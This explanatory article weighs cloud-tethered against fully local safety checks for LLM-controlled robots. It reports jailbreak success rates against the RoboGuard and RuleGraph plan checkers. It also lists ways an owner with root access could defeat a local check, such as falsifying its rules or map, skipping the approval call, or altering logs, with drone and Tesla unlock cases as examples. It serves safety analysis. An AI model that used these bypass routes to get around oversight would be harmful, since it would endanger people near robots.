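# Cloud-tethered and fully local control of robots as a means of enforcing safety

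## What does it mean to keep a robot's safety checks on the manufacturer's server?

A cloud-tethered robot needs a remote server for some part of its planning, safety checking or permission to run. The vendor, which is either the robot's manufacturer or the supplier of its AI model, runs that server. A fully local robot needs no such server, because its models and safety checks all run on its own computer or on other hardware its owner controls. Some product families include both kinds. Google DeepMind (2026) offers Gemini Robotics ER 2, a task-planning model that developers access over the internet, and Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which runs on the robot itself.

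The location of the safety checks began to matter when engineers started using large language models to control robots. People can give such a model almost any instruction they can put into words, including harmful ones, and its training does not reliably make it refuse the harmful ones. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on the security and privacy of these robots, cites experiments in which researchers used jailbreaks, prompts that make a model do what its safety training or rules forbid, on the wheeled Clearpath Jackal and the four-legged Unitree Go2.

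Researchers have developed separate programs that check what a robot is about to do. However accurate these programs are, the owner, meaning whoever holds the robot and can open or reprogram it, may be able to delete or replace them. The owner can do this with root access, which is full administrative control of the robot's computer. One way to put the check out of the owner's reach is to move either the check or the model to the vendor's server.

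### From an instruction to a moving arm

Suppose an owner tells a household robot with wheels and one arm to clear a stove that has a hot pan on it. There are three layers of software between the owner's instruction and the robot's movement.

First, the planner breaks the instruction into steps: drive to the stove, grip the pan, carry it to the counter, set it down. The planner is usually a language model, often one that also takes in images. The next layer turns each step into motion. Some engineers let the planner call only actions from a fixed list, such as a function that drives the robot to a named place. Others use a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements without a fixed list. Finally, the low-level controller converts the movement into motor commands that the joints can carry out.

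Gong and colleagues write this chain as functions. The planner G produces a plan p = G(u, o) from the instruction u and the observations o. A policy Π, which can be a VLA, produces an action a = Π(o, p). The controller K produces motor commands c = K(a, x), where x is the current state of the robot's body. A safety check placed between G and Π receives the whole plan before the robot acts on it, while one placed after K receives only motor commands, with no information about their purpose.

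A plan checker, also called a guardrail, is a program outside the planner that tests each proposed plan against safety rules before the robot acts. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the decision gate in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, and pair it with an "action gate" at the motors. One of their examples is a hot pan. Setting it down on bare wood breaks no limit on force or speed, so the decision gate has to catch that plan. If a child walks into the robot's path while it is carrying the pan to the counter, the action gate has to widen the robot's clearance at once. In their example, the clearance is 1.0 m for a hot load and 0.3 m when a collision is the only danger.

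Whether a safety check can move to a server depends largely on how much delay it can tolerate. A plan check runs when there is a new plan and can usually wait, but obstacle avoidance can't. *ABot-N0* (2026), a technical report on a navigation model, describes a robot whose planner runs on a cloud server while its vision-language-action model and controller run on board, so that it keeps avoiding obstacles when the network fails.

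The same model can also plan a robot's actions and check whether they are safe. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. According to The Robot Report, a new benchmark published with the model measures, among other things, whether the planning model refuses unsafe tool calls. Replacing the planner in such a robot also replaces the model that judges safety.

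### Four things a vendor can keep

How much a robot can do without the manufacturer's server depends on which parts of the model run there. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the large part of the VLA runs in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot turns its output into movements, with about 250 milliseconds between observation and action. Without the server, the owner of a stove-clearing robot of this design would still have the arm, cameras, decoder and controller, but these couldn't work out how to grip a pan from the camera images. With the ABot-N0 split, the robot could still drive to the stove, but nothing on board could work out what clearing it involves. ER 2 leaves the owner with still more. Its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists no required hardware or software, so the owner may have chosen or written everything on the robot, while Google controls only the planner.

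The usual reason for such designs is computing power. Models of this size are slow and need special hardware, as *Gemini Robotics* explains, and a robot may not be able to carry that hardware. The ABot-N0 planner ran on a server with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card that any owner can buy. In these cases, the manufacturer's control over the owner seems to be a side effect of where the computers are.

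A vendor can instead keep only the plan check on its server. The robot's own planner drafts the steps for the pan, the robot uploads them with a description of the kitchen, and the server returns an approval or a refusal. The owner has everything the robot needs to work, including the planner, VLA and controller, as well as the few lines of code that make it wait for approval.

A lease is a permission to operate that expires unless the server renews it, say once a day. The server doesn't need to receive any plans to renew it. The owner again holds everything, including the code that checks whether the lease has expired.

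A permission can also cover a single task. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) tests whether a physical safety check makes such permissions unnecessary. The researchers wrote eleven actions that lay outside the robot's signed mission but broke no physical safety rule, and added seven legitimate ones for comparison. The safety check alone let all eleven through. Adding a second gate that compared each action with the signed mission blocked all eleven and still let the seven legitimate actions run. These results don't measure how often such attacks succeed, because the researchers designed the eleven actions to pass the safety check. They do illustrate that an action can be physically safe but unauthorized. For example, a robot could carry the pan gently out of the front door and hand it to a stranger without breaking any rule about force, speed or clearance.

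A lease in this technical sense differs from a rental contract, although the two can serve the same end. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025), the contract for the company's four-legged robot, forbids customers to reverse-engineer the machine or use it as a weapon, and makes the software licence "subject to your compliance". If a customer breaks the terms, the company may cancel the lease, claim damages or repossess the robot, but these remedies take time, and the robot can still run in the meantime.

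A Boston Dynamics spokesperson told Semafor that the company had cancelled a sale because it risked undermining its pledge against weaponised robots (*Worker backlash over flash bang grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal*). A vendor can refuse a sale only before delivery. After that it needs another way to control the robot, and the obvious one is a channel for software updates and remote shutdown. After the art collective MSCHF used a Spot in a 2021 stunt called "Spot's Rampage", Gizmodo Australia wrote that Boston Dynamics could remotely disable the robot of a user who broke the terms of sale. But the company's 2025 lease doesn't name remote disabling among its remedies, though it reserves "any other right or remedy" available by law. Under this arrangement, the owner has a complete robot that works until a shutdown command arrives, and also has the program that receives the command.

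### The enforcement argument

The case for using a server against owners seems to have no standard statement in robotics. What follows is a reconstruction.

1. A safety check on the robot is a program on the robot's computer.
2. An owner with root access can delete or replace any program on that computer.
3. So a local check can't bind an owner who wants it gone.
4. Root access to the robot gives the owner no power over the vendor's server.
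5. Nobody can delete what they never held. If a task needs something that exists only on the server, the owner can get the task done only on the vendor's terms.

When robotics researchers argue for checks that nothing can bypass, they usually have a threat other than tampering in mind. Kim and colleagues call their guardrail "non-bypassable", meaning that every proposal from the robot's own models must pass through it before reaching the motors. Their definition doesn't cover a person who uninstalls it.

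The closest published argument concerns ordinary software. Specialists in software protection study the "man-at-the-end" attacker, such as someone who bypasses a licence check or cheats in a game. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter and Schrittwieser, 2023) defines this attacker as having full control over the system on which the software runs. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) argues that a defender facing such an attacker can rely only on protections inside the software and on remote servers. According to that paper, practical protections, such as scrambling the code or having a server ask the program to prove that nobody has altered it (remote attestation), are meant to delay attackers and raise their costs, not to stop them completely. Cryptography can give strong guarantees,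 but it is rarely practical because it slows software by several orders of magnitude.

Step 2 needs a caveat, because having a robot doesn't automatically give someone root access to it. Another survey titled *SoK* (2025), this one on humanoid robots, describes secure boot, in which a chip starts only software that carries an approved digital signature. Nvidia's Jetson boards, the family that ABot-N0 uses, support it. Locking a robot this way may prevent its owner from replacing the software, even if no server is involved. The argument above is about owners who already have root access, because the vendor granted it or the lock failed.

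The argument relies mostly on step 5, which holds for only some tethers, depending on whether the vendor withholds a capability or a permission.

Withholding a capability means keeping the model that provides it off the robot. Suppose the planner runs on the server, together with a check on its output, and the server sends back only plans that pass. The owner can't get around the check by deleting files on the robot, because the planner isn't there. To have the robot move a pan without passing the check, the owner has to find another planner.

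When the server withholds permission, the model is still on the robot, but other software makes it wait. Suppose the planner, the VLA and the controller all run on the robot, which sends each plan to the server and holds still until the server approves it. The owner cannot change the rules on the server, but the program that makes the robot wait runs on the robot itself, and an owner with root access can rewrite that program to skip the request. Step 5 does not apply, because the task needs only approval from the server.

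Of the four things a vendor can keep, only the model is a capability from the start. A plan check on its own, a lease and a shutdown command are permissions, which depend on a program on the robot that obeys the server. A vendor can strengthen them by tying them to something the robot lacks, for instance by serving the planner only to robots with a valid lease. The update channel is mixed because it can deliver both the shutdown command and an improved VLA, which is a capability the owner doesn't yet have.

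### Whom should the tether stop?

Four adversaries could turn the stove-clearing robot to harm.

- A user who only types or speaks prompts, and who tries to talk the planner into throwing the pan at someone.
- An owner with root access, who can delete the check, edit the planner's instructions or install a different planner.
- An outsider on the network, who owns nothing in the kitchen and tries to break into the robot or tamper with its messages.
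- The vendor itself, or whoever has taken over its server.

Keeping a robot's safety checks on the manufacturer's server is meant to stop an owner with root access from deleting them. It isn't needed against a user who can only send prompts, because that user can't delete the checks and a competent plan checker works as well on the robot as on a server.

Research on robot security mostly classifies attackers by what they know. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B et al., 2026) uses three grades: black-box attackers have only the voice or text input, gray-box attackers know some components, and white-box attackers know the whole system, including the model weights. It calls white-box attacks the least practical and associates them with malicious insiders or a full leak. That judgement seems too optimistic for a fully local robot, because any owner with root access is in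 the insider's position. Knowledge is also the wrong measure here, because the owner's advantage is the power to change the system. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans. In tests, even the white-box attacker, who had access to RoboGuard's internal state, could only use it to write better prompts. An owner can delete a checker without understanding how it works.

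The tether doesn't itself protect a robot against outsiders, and it adds a connection that someone has to secure. It also makes the robot more vulnerable to the vendor, or to an intruder on the vendor's server. Gong and colleagues note that a compromised cloud service can manipulate the information that reaches a robot's model and so influence what the robot does. The intruder can use the ordinary tether and doesn't need the vendor to have hidden a backdoor, an undisclosed way into the robot, because a robot that moves the pan when the server approves will also move it when an intruder forges that approval.

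## Who can switch off a safety check that runs on the robot?

An owner with root access can delete a local safety check, but there are less noticeable ways to defeat it. A plan checker relies on a list of rules, a map of the surroundings and several programs that pass information to one another, and changing any of these can change which plans it approves. RoboGuard, a plan checker built by Ravichandran and colleagues, is a useful example because they documented each part and other researchers have since retested it.

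### How RoboGuard checks a plan

Before the robot starts work, whoever sets up RoboGuard gives it general safety rules and a description of the robot. The rules are plain sentences, such as an instruction never to block an emergency exit. A simple program can't check a plan against a rule like that, because the rule doesn't identify which doors in the building are emergency exits.

While the robot is working, a language model turns the general rules into constraints for the current scene. It receives the rules, a description of the robot and a semantic graph, which maps regions, objects and the connections between them. The model reasons step by step and writes the constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Ravichandran and colleagues call it the "root-of-trust" model and shield it from the user's prompts, so a user who has persuaded the planner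 to do something harmful can't prompt this model as well.

The remaining work doesn't need a language model. A program converts the constraints into an automaton, a set of states with a rule for moving between them as each action comes in. It then runs the proposed plan through the automaton.

Take the stove-clearing robot in a home with two rooms, a kitchen and a nursery where a child is asleep. One rule is to keep hot objects away from children. The graph places a hot pan in the kitchen and the child in the nursery, and the model writes:

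G ¬goto(nursery)

The automaton for this constraint has two states, "safe" and "violated". It starts in "safe" and stays there for every action except goto(nursery), which moves it to "violated", and no action moves it back. Suppose a jailbroken planner proposes to pick up the pan, drive to the nursery and put the pan down. The automaton is still in "safe" after the pick-up, but the drive to the nursery moves it to "violated", so the plan fails the check.

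RoboGuard then uses a technique called control synthesis to search for a replacement sequence of actions that the automaton accepts and that stays as close as possible to what the user wanted. In this home, the robot might pick up the pan and put it down again in the kitchen.

The constraint in this example is stricter than the rule, because it keeps the robot out of the nursery even when its gripper is empty. A better translation would be G(holding(pan) → ¬goto(nursery)), which bars the robot from the nursery only while it holds the pan. The automaton enforces any formula exactly, even a wrong one, so the whole guarantee depends on what the language model writes.

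### How well it works against prompts

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with 70 harmful prompts in three kinds of environment. It reduced the rate at which the robot's planner carried out unsafe plans from 92.3% to 2.3%, with no reported loss of performance on safe plans. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state and adapt the prompts to it, 5.2% of the attacks succeeded.

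The step-by-step reasoning accounts for much of this. In a separate comparison, 12.8% of unsafe plans got through when the checking model had to write its constraints without reasoning first, against 4.3% when it could reason. Each check took one query to the model and about 4,330 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers also ran RoboGuard on a real Clearpath Jackal robot, where the checker had to work from a graph that the robot built of its surroundings as it drove.

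An independent test gave somewhat worse results. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) tested the same 70 harmful behaviours with new attack prompts from RoboPAIR, a program that rewrites a request until a robot's planner accepts it. Four of the 70 attacks (5.71%) got past RoboGuard, and seven (10%) did when the attacker received the checker's rules, formulas and verdicts after every attempt. The new prompts may explain the difference from the original figures, and with only 70 attacks, a few successes change the percentage a lot.

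Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard to a wrong formula. One instruction included leaving an oven on with its door open. RoboGuard's model should have generated a formula that forbids switching the oven on, but it generated G(!switchoff(oven)), which forbids switching it off. Another instruction had the robot remove a carbon monoxide detector from its outlet and put it on a closet shelf. The model's formulas forbade only switching the detector off, and they also required the detector to end up on the shelf.

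### A checker with more stages

Taheri and colleagues designed RuleGraph so that one bad translation would not be enough to defeat the check. It starts much as RoboGuard does, with a language model that turns six general principles into rules for the current scene without access to the user's instruction. RuleGraph keeps these rules in plain English.

RuleGraph then splits the instruction into parts and judges each in the context of the whole. It drops the harmful parts and builds a goal from the rest. For each relevant rule, it writes a separate plan to reach this goal. A judging model tests each plan against its rule and sends it back for revision if it fails, for up to seven rounds. RuleGraph then merges the plans in pairs, testing each merged plan against the combined rules, until one plan satisfies them all. The planner has to explain how its plan avoids harm, but RuleGraph withholds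 the explanation from the judge so that a persuasive argument can't get an unsafe plan approved.

One of their examples is an instruction to tidy a living room, switch on the television and balance an open bottle on top of it. RuleGraph leaves out the bottle step and does the rest. RoboGuard and SafePlan, an older checker that screens the instruction before verifying the plan, tend to accept or reject such a request as a whole. To measure the difference, the team wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which hide one attack among legitimate tasks.

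| Plan checker | Attacks that succeeded, 70 harmful prompts | Same, attacker sees the checker's decisions | Attacks that succeeded, 97 longer instructions | Longer instructions handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | 5.71% | 10.00% | 9.28% | 16.49% |
| SafePlan | 2.86% | 8.57% | 5.15% | 19.59% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.51% |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 purely safe instructions in a further test, so it doesn't block attacks simply by refusing everything. Part of the gain comes from handling the rules separately. When the researchers had a single planning step handle all the rules, two of the 97 attacks succeeded and the share of correct results fell to 67.01%. Still, zero successes in 70 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of around 4%, and the researchers who designed RuleGraph also wrote the longer instructions used to test it. They don't claim that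 it can prevent every attack.

The extra stages also require more queries. The living-room task needed five planning steps, each with at least one query to write a plan and one to judge it. That makes at least ten queries, plus those that prepared the rules and the goal, while RoboGuard needs one. A robot with a small computer may not be able to run a checker like RuleGraph on board at a useful speed.

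### What an owner can change

No attacker in these tests alters the robot, not even the best-informed attacker against RuleGraph, who receives the output of nearly every stage. The survey by Huang and colleagues covers more kinds of attack, including planning models secretly trained to misbehave when triggered, but it too is limited to attacks on the robot's reasoning and planning.

An owner with root access could change any of these parts of a robot that runs RoboGuard:

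- The safety rules. The checking model derives its constraints from them, so a missing rule produces no constraint.
- The robot description, from which the model learns what the robot can do.
- The semantic graph. If the child is missing from it, nothing makes the nursery a forbidden room.
- The checking model itself, or the fixed instructions that come with every query to it.
- The program that builds the automaton and compares the plan with it.
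- The call that hands each plan to RoboGuard and waits for the answer.
- The connection to the motors. The controller carries out commands, and an owner can send it commands that never came from the planner.

The checker keeps running if someone changes the rules, the description or the graph. It would still produce formulas and approve plans, and a log would show that it had checked every plan. Finding out whether the robot was still safe would therefore require inspecting the checker's inputs as well as confirming that it ran.

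The figures of zero for RuleGraph and 2.3% for RoboGuard apply to a checker that receives every plan and whose inputs haven't been falsified. An owner can keep plans from reaching the checker or feed it false inputs. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists RoboGuard's code as a public Python repository of only 12.7 kilobytes.

More checks of the same kind would not help much against the robot's owner either. Several of RoboGuard's developers now argue for defences throughout the robot. "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end," Hamed Hassani, one of them, says in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). The group proposes written rules in the model's standing instructions, checkpoints at several stages and training data that includes information about safety. These are sensible defences against jailbreaks and ordinary mistakes, but an owner who can remove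 one checkpoint from a fully local robot can remove the others, unless a hardware anchor such as secure boot protects them.

The robot in the RoboGuard tests was only partly local, because its planner and its checker both used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that runs on remote servers. Taheri and colleagues used the same model for every part of every system in their main comparison. The owner of such a robot can't edit GPT-4o, but the server only answers the queries it receives, and the rules, the graph and the code that acts on the answers are all on the owner's side.

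When Taheri and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of attacks that got past RoboGuard rose from 5.71% to 10%, while the share that got past RuleGraph stayed at zero. Both models run on servers, so these results don't show how well either checker would work with a model small enough to run on the robot.

### What drone owners did with DJI's no-fly zones

Few people own a robot with a plan checker, so there is little record of what owners do with the checker. There is a longer record for drones. DJI, the world's largest drone manufacturer, introduced a system called GEO in 2013 to keep its drones away from places such as airports and prisons.

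The drone itself ran the check, comparing its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones (Fortune, 2015). *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones* (Schneier, 2015) described an update that added a list of coordinates around Washington, D.C., to the drone's computer. The motors would not start within a 15-mile restricted zone. According to DJI's guide for app developers, *Unlock Flyzone Sample* (2024), a drone already in the air stopped and hovered at the edge of a zone, and the pilot could not push it further with the control sticks.

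Pilots with a good reason could unlock some zones. Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS* (2021), a help page for a mapping app, describes two kinds. In an authorization zone, a pilot with a verified DJI account could lift the block without waiting for approval. In a restricted zone, the pilot had to apply to DJI. Once DJI approved the request, its server issued a licence with an expiry date and the serial number of one drone's flight controller. The pilot's app downloaded the licence and copied it to the drone, which would then take off in that zone.

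DJI decided on its server who could fly where, and software on the drone enforced the decision. The drone needed nothing else from the server to fly, so that software was all that stopped it from flying over an airport without permission.

Schneier, a security specialist, compared the arrangement to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and music, and predicted that it would fail in the same ways. By 2017, people were selling ways around it. Vice's *Drone Pilots Are Buying Russian Software to Hack Their Way Past* reported that some pilots were paying hundreds of dollars for modifications. Coptersafe, a small online business in Russia, sold them as software and as circuit boards. Some of the boards left the no-fly map unchanged and fed false data to the drone's GPS software, the equivalent of giving a robot a false semantic graph. A Coptersafe spokesperson praised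 DJI's safety efforts but thought that "limitations should be set according to local laws".

DJI responded with software updates to block the modifications, according to SiliconANGLE's *DJI updates drone software to prevent flight restriction hacking* (2017). DJI's technology security director, Victor Wang, warned that modified drones could fly unstably and condemned anyone who modified one for illegal or unsafe use. According to the article, Coptersafe's products could also remove limits on altitude and speed.

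Owners have since replaced DJI's software on a much larger scale, in war. Russian developers distribute a custom firmware called "1001" that adapts consumer DJI drones for use in Ukraine. SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer* says almost 200,000 Russian drones had this firmware in March 2025 and describes it as resistant to false GPS signals. The developers had built their own distribution network of servers and operator terminals. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reported that intruders broke into those servers in July 2025, put false messages on the terminals and disabled the system. An analysis from Tufts University says the developers later checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes.

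An army's drone units are not typical owners, and they care more about resistance to GPS interference than about no-fly zones. The reports show that modifications were on sale to civilian pilots and roughly what they cost, but not how many people bought them.

### Why DJI gave up the hard limit

In January 2024, DJI began replacing its no-fly zones with warnings in the United Kingdom and several EU countries. It did the same in the United States on 13 January 2025, turning restricted zones into "enhanced warning zones", where the app alerts the pilot but does not stop the drone (DJI, 2025). In November 2025, DJI extended the change to the rest of the world and announced that it would retire its service for unlock requests in early 2026 (DJI, 2025).

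In a statement defending the American change, DJI cites the burden on legitimate pilots and doesn't mention hackers among its reasons. A pilot could get instant approval from the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and still have to wait while DJI reviewed an application by hand. The company says this was especially hard on public safety agencies, whose work can't wait. It also argues that regulators hold the pilot responsible, never made geofencing compulsory, and chose other tools, such as Remote ID, a signal that works like a number plate. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that the FAA confirmed it doesn't require geofencing.

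The statement also says GEO has always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That is hard to reconcile with a drone that would not take off in a restricted zone until DJI had approved the flight, but it fairly describes what the system could achieve. A commenter under Schneier's post argued similarly in 2015 that the zones made sense because they weren't meant to stop malice. A pilot who did not know an airport was nearby would not have paid hundreds of dollars to fly over it.

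Brendan Schulman, a drone law specialist quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025), worried that removing DJI's American no-fly zones could have an enormous impact, especially among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Engadget also recalls that a small DJI drone damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. That collision happened days before DJI removed the zones, so the removal can't have caused it. DJI reports no evidence of increased risk in Europe after a year of warnings, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion and published no figures with it.

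Local checks may be even easier to remove from robots than from drones. DJI didn't give its customers root access, so someone first had to find a way past the company's protections, and most pilots then had to buy that workaround. An owner who receives a robot with root access can skip both steps. Where a vendor does lock its robot, the drone trade suggests that the average owner's skill matters little, because one capable seller can supply everyone else.

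## Does serving the model or the check from the cloud stop a determined owner?

How much control a server gives the vendor depends on what the owner still has after disconnecting the robot. If the planner is on board, the robot lacks only the server's approval, but if the planner runs on the server, the owner has to replace it.

### A remote check still needs a gate on the robot

When only the plan checker runs on the vendor's server, an owner with root access can rewrite the program that makes the robot wait for approval. To try to prevent this, the vendor could have the server sign every approval with a secret key, so that nobody else can forge one, and have the robot verify the signature before it moves.

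But the program that verifies signatures is also on the robot, so the owner can make it accept every plan without forging a signature.

A remote check therefore works only if something on the robot blocks plans that the server hasn't approved, and that block is a local safety check. It is as exposed to tampering as the call that hands each plan to RoboGuard, but it is small. Verifying the server's signature takes little computing power and the code rarely changes, so a manufacturer could put it in a locked chip between the computer and the motors. A checker that needs a large language model wouldn't fit there. In such a robot, however, the lock on the chip stops the owner, and the server only decides which plans to approve.

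A server can also help the vendor notice tampering. If a robot used to submit forty plans a day and now submits none, but still downloads updates, its owner has probably bypassed the check. The vendor can then withdraw something the owner wants, as Tesla has done with cars.

### How Tesla responded to owners who unlocked its driving software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a human driver has to supervise. Where regulators haven't approved it, a software lock keeps it off. The car still has the necessary computer, because Tesla builds the same one into every vehicle, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*.

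By April 2026, owners could buy small devices for about €500 that connect to the car's internal network and activate FSD in countries where it isn't approved, according to Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access*. The devices could get around the lock because Tesla had withheld only the permission to use FSD.

Owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey then reported that Tesla had woken their cars remotely, detected the devices and removed FSD, which left the cars with basic Autopilot. According to Carscoops, their screens showed the message "Your vehicle has detected an unauthorized third-party device." Tesla permanently banned some Chinese owners from FSD, even though they had paid for it. Tesla also warned owners by email that it might refuse warranty repairs and that they would be liable for any accident while using the devices.

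Much of this comes from the owners themselves, but the main point has official support. South Korea's transport ministry announced on 23 April that it had asked the police to investigate unauthorised activation. Asia Business Daily's report on the announcement, *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request*, says that Tesla responds by deactivating the feature remotely, and that the ministry had been monitoring the practice since late March, after Tesla's Korean subsidiary reported a software vulnerability.

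South Korean authorities had recorded 85 attempts at unauthorised activation by 28 April, according to The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded*. In October, police in Seoul booked 80 people and seized 21 devices. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police book 80 people for illegally activating Tesla's Full Self-Driving mode* reports that one suspect, an IT worker, built his device using information from the code-sharing site GitHub. A conviction carries up to two years' imprisonment or a fine of about $15,000.

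So a vendor can withdraw a feature after an owner has tampered with the machine, but two conditions helped Tesla here. The cars stayed connected, and the devices that bypassed Tesla's lock didn't give owners their own copy of FSD to reinstall. A robot owner with root access could copy the planner and VLA before tampering with the check, then keep the robot offline.

Tesla also needed evidence of tampering, and Electrek reports that the company looked for abnormal behaviour in the cars' logs. The Korean suspects exchanged advice on how to stop their cars from recording the activation. An owner may be able to alter a machine's logs as well as a safety check stored on it, so a vendor that relies on either has much the same problem. None of the reports indicates how many owners escaped detection.

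### What OpenAI took away from a motorised rifle

When the model itself runs on the server, the vendor has something more substantial to withdraw. The best-known case involves a home-made weapon.

In a video that spread online around the start of 2025, an engineer who calls himself STS 3D told ChatGPT that they were under attack from the front left and front right. A rifle on a motorised mount beside him then turned and fired what appeared to be blanks in both directions. Tangermann, in *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull*, linked the project to OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets a developer's program hold spoken conversations with a model on OpenAI's servers.

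In January 2025, OpenAI cut off the developer who had built a ChatGPT-powered robotic sentry rifle. He lost his API access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system*. A spokesperson told Futurism that OpenAI had "proactively identified this violation of our policies" and had told the developer to stop before Futurism got in touch, as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*. OpenAI's policies prohibit weapons work and the automation of some systems that could endanger people.

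It isn't clear how much OpenAI could have learned from its server alone. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*, the service interpreted the developer's speech and returned directions that the machine could follow. The server would therefore have received his spoken commands and any instructions he had written for the model, but none of the reports describes it receiving pictures of the rifle. His warning about an attack from the front left could just as well have come from someone playing a video game.

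Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI had viewed the video, but OpenAI didn't mention that in the statement Gizmodo quotes. If OpenAI learned of the rifle from the viral video, a more discreet developer might have kept his access, whereas if it found the rifle by monitoring its own service, it might catch that developer too.

STS 3D still had the rifle, the mount, the motors and whatever software of his own connected them to the model. He had lost access to the model, which turned speech into directions, but Gizmodo pointed out that many open-source models could do the same job. He didn't answer Futurism's request for comment, and it is unclear whether he connected another model.

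This model was easy to replace because turning "front left" into an angle for a motor takes little intelligence. The owner of the stove-clearing robot would lose much more if the vendor withdrew a model that recognises a pan among other objects, works out how to grip it and plans a route to the counter. The harder it is to replace what the server provides, the more the vendor can use it to control the owner.

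### Google's local models and their trusted testers

Google DeepMind sells both cloud-based and local robot models, so its products give some idea of what a local replacement can do. In June 2025 it released Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA for two-armed robots that runs on the robot itself and needs no data network. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, reports that the model can unzip bags and fold clothes from natural-language instructions, and recommends it for places with poor or no connectivity.

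The model doesn't include everything a safe robot needs. Parada distinguishes physical safety, which low-level controllers handle, from semantic safety, which concerns whether an instruction is harmful given its meaning and the situation. Google handled semantic safety through its Live API, an online interface to its Gemini models. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) recommends that developers connect the VLA to an Embodied Reasoning model, a separate kind of model that Google's robots use for planning. The card also lists new jailbreaking techniques among the risks of misuse.

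A robot built this way runs its VLA on board, while the reasoning model that checks for harm runs elsewhere. If the developer never connects the reasoning model, or an owner later disconnects it, the robot can still grip, lift and carry. The design is a remote check on a local model, so it has the weakness described above.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for the second version, published on 30 July 2026, keeps this division. It again recommends an Embodied Reasoning model for semantic safety, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and hardware-specific safety mechanisms. The card also argues that the model reduces the usual risks of generated content because it produces only physical actions and no text. This prevents harmful writing, but a robot's actions can still injure someone, for example when it is holding a hot pan.

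Google also controls who uses these models by vetting users. It distributes On-Device 2 only to "trusted testers", who have to sign up, and it released the first version on the same terms. A vendor has to judge the customer before it hands over a local model. A cloud tether lets the vendor intervene during use, so OpenAI could serve its model to almost anyone and cut off STS 3D when it learned what he was doing. Neither of Google's model cards describes a way to disable a copy that a tester already has.

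This may help explain how Google released its 2026 models. Developers can use Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planning model on Google's servers, through the company's AI Studio website, while On-Device 2 is available only to early-access partners. But location can't be the whole explanation, because Google also limits its larger VLA to early-access partners (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Google said it restricted the first On-Device model to learn how people used it and to gather feedback, which companies also do with unfinished products.

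Vetting applies only to the person who first receives the model. A tester could later sell the robot with the model still on it, or an employee could copy the files. Google's choice of testers also doesn't affect models that other developers publish for anyone to download.

### How good is a local substitute?

Google compared its first On-Device model with the larger Gemini Robotics model, which runs mostly in the cloud, and with the best earlier model that could run on a robot. The figures below are approximate because they come from descriptions of Google's charts. The ranges in the first row cover three kinds of change from the training conditions: what the robot saw, how people worded the instructions, and the movements it had to make.

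| Test | Gemini Robotics (cloud) | Gemini Robotics On-Device | Best earlier on-device model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in new conditions, nine tasks | 60–75% | 52–74% | 11–36% |
| Success after training on new tasks with fewer than 100 examples, seven tasks | 80% | 68% | 53% |

The model card describes the two Google models' performance as similar, which is fair for the first row but less so for the second, where they differ by about 12 percentage points. The cloud model also did better at following both easy and hard instructions. Google ran these tests on its own products.

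The older model's results are more relevant to a determined owner. In new conditions it succeeded at most 36% of the time, while the cloud model never fell below about 60%. After training on particular tasks, the older model reached about two-thirds of the cloud model's success rate. These results come from different tasks, so they don't measure exactly how much training helped. Still, they suggest that an owner who wants a general helper loses more performance by leaving the cloud than one who wants a robot for a single task, which could be a harmful one, and is willing to demonstrate that task dozens of times.

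On-Device 2 learns to control new robots much better than its predecessor. Google trained both versions further on two robots that neither had encountered before, using increasing amounts of data per task. On the Dexmate robot, the new version's success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6%, and the old version's from 13.3% to 33.3%. On the SO101, the new version rose from 6.7% to 53.3%, and the old one from zero to 6.7%. The SO101 percentages are consistent with as few as 15 attempts each, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain, but the gap between the versions is too wide for that to matter much.

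According to Parada, adapting the new version to another two-armed robot takes a few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples. That makes adaptation practical for a small team without a robotics laboratory, if Google accepts the team as a tester.

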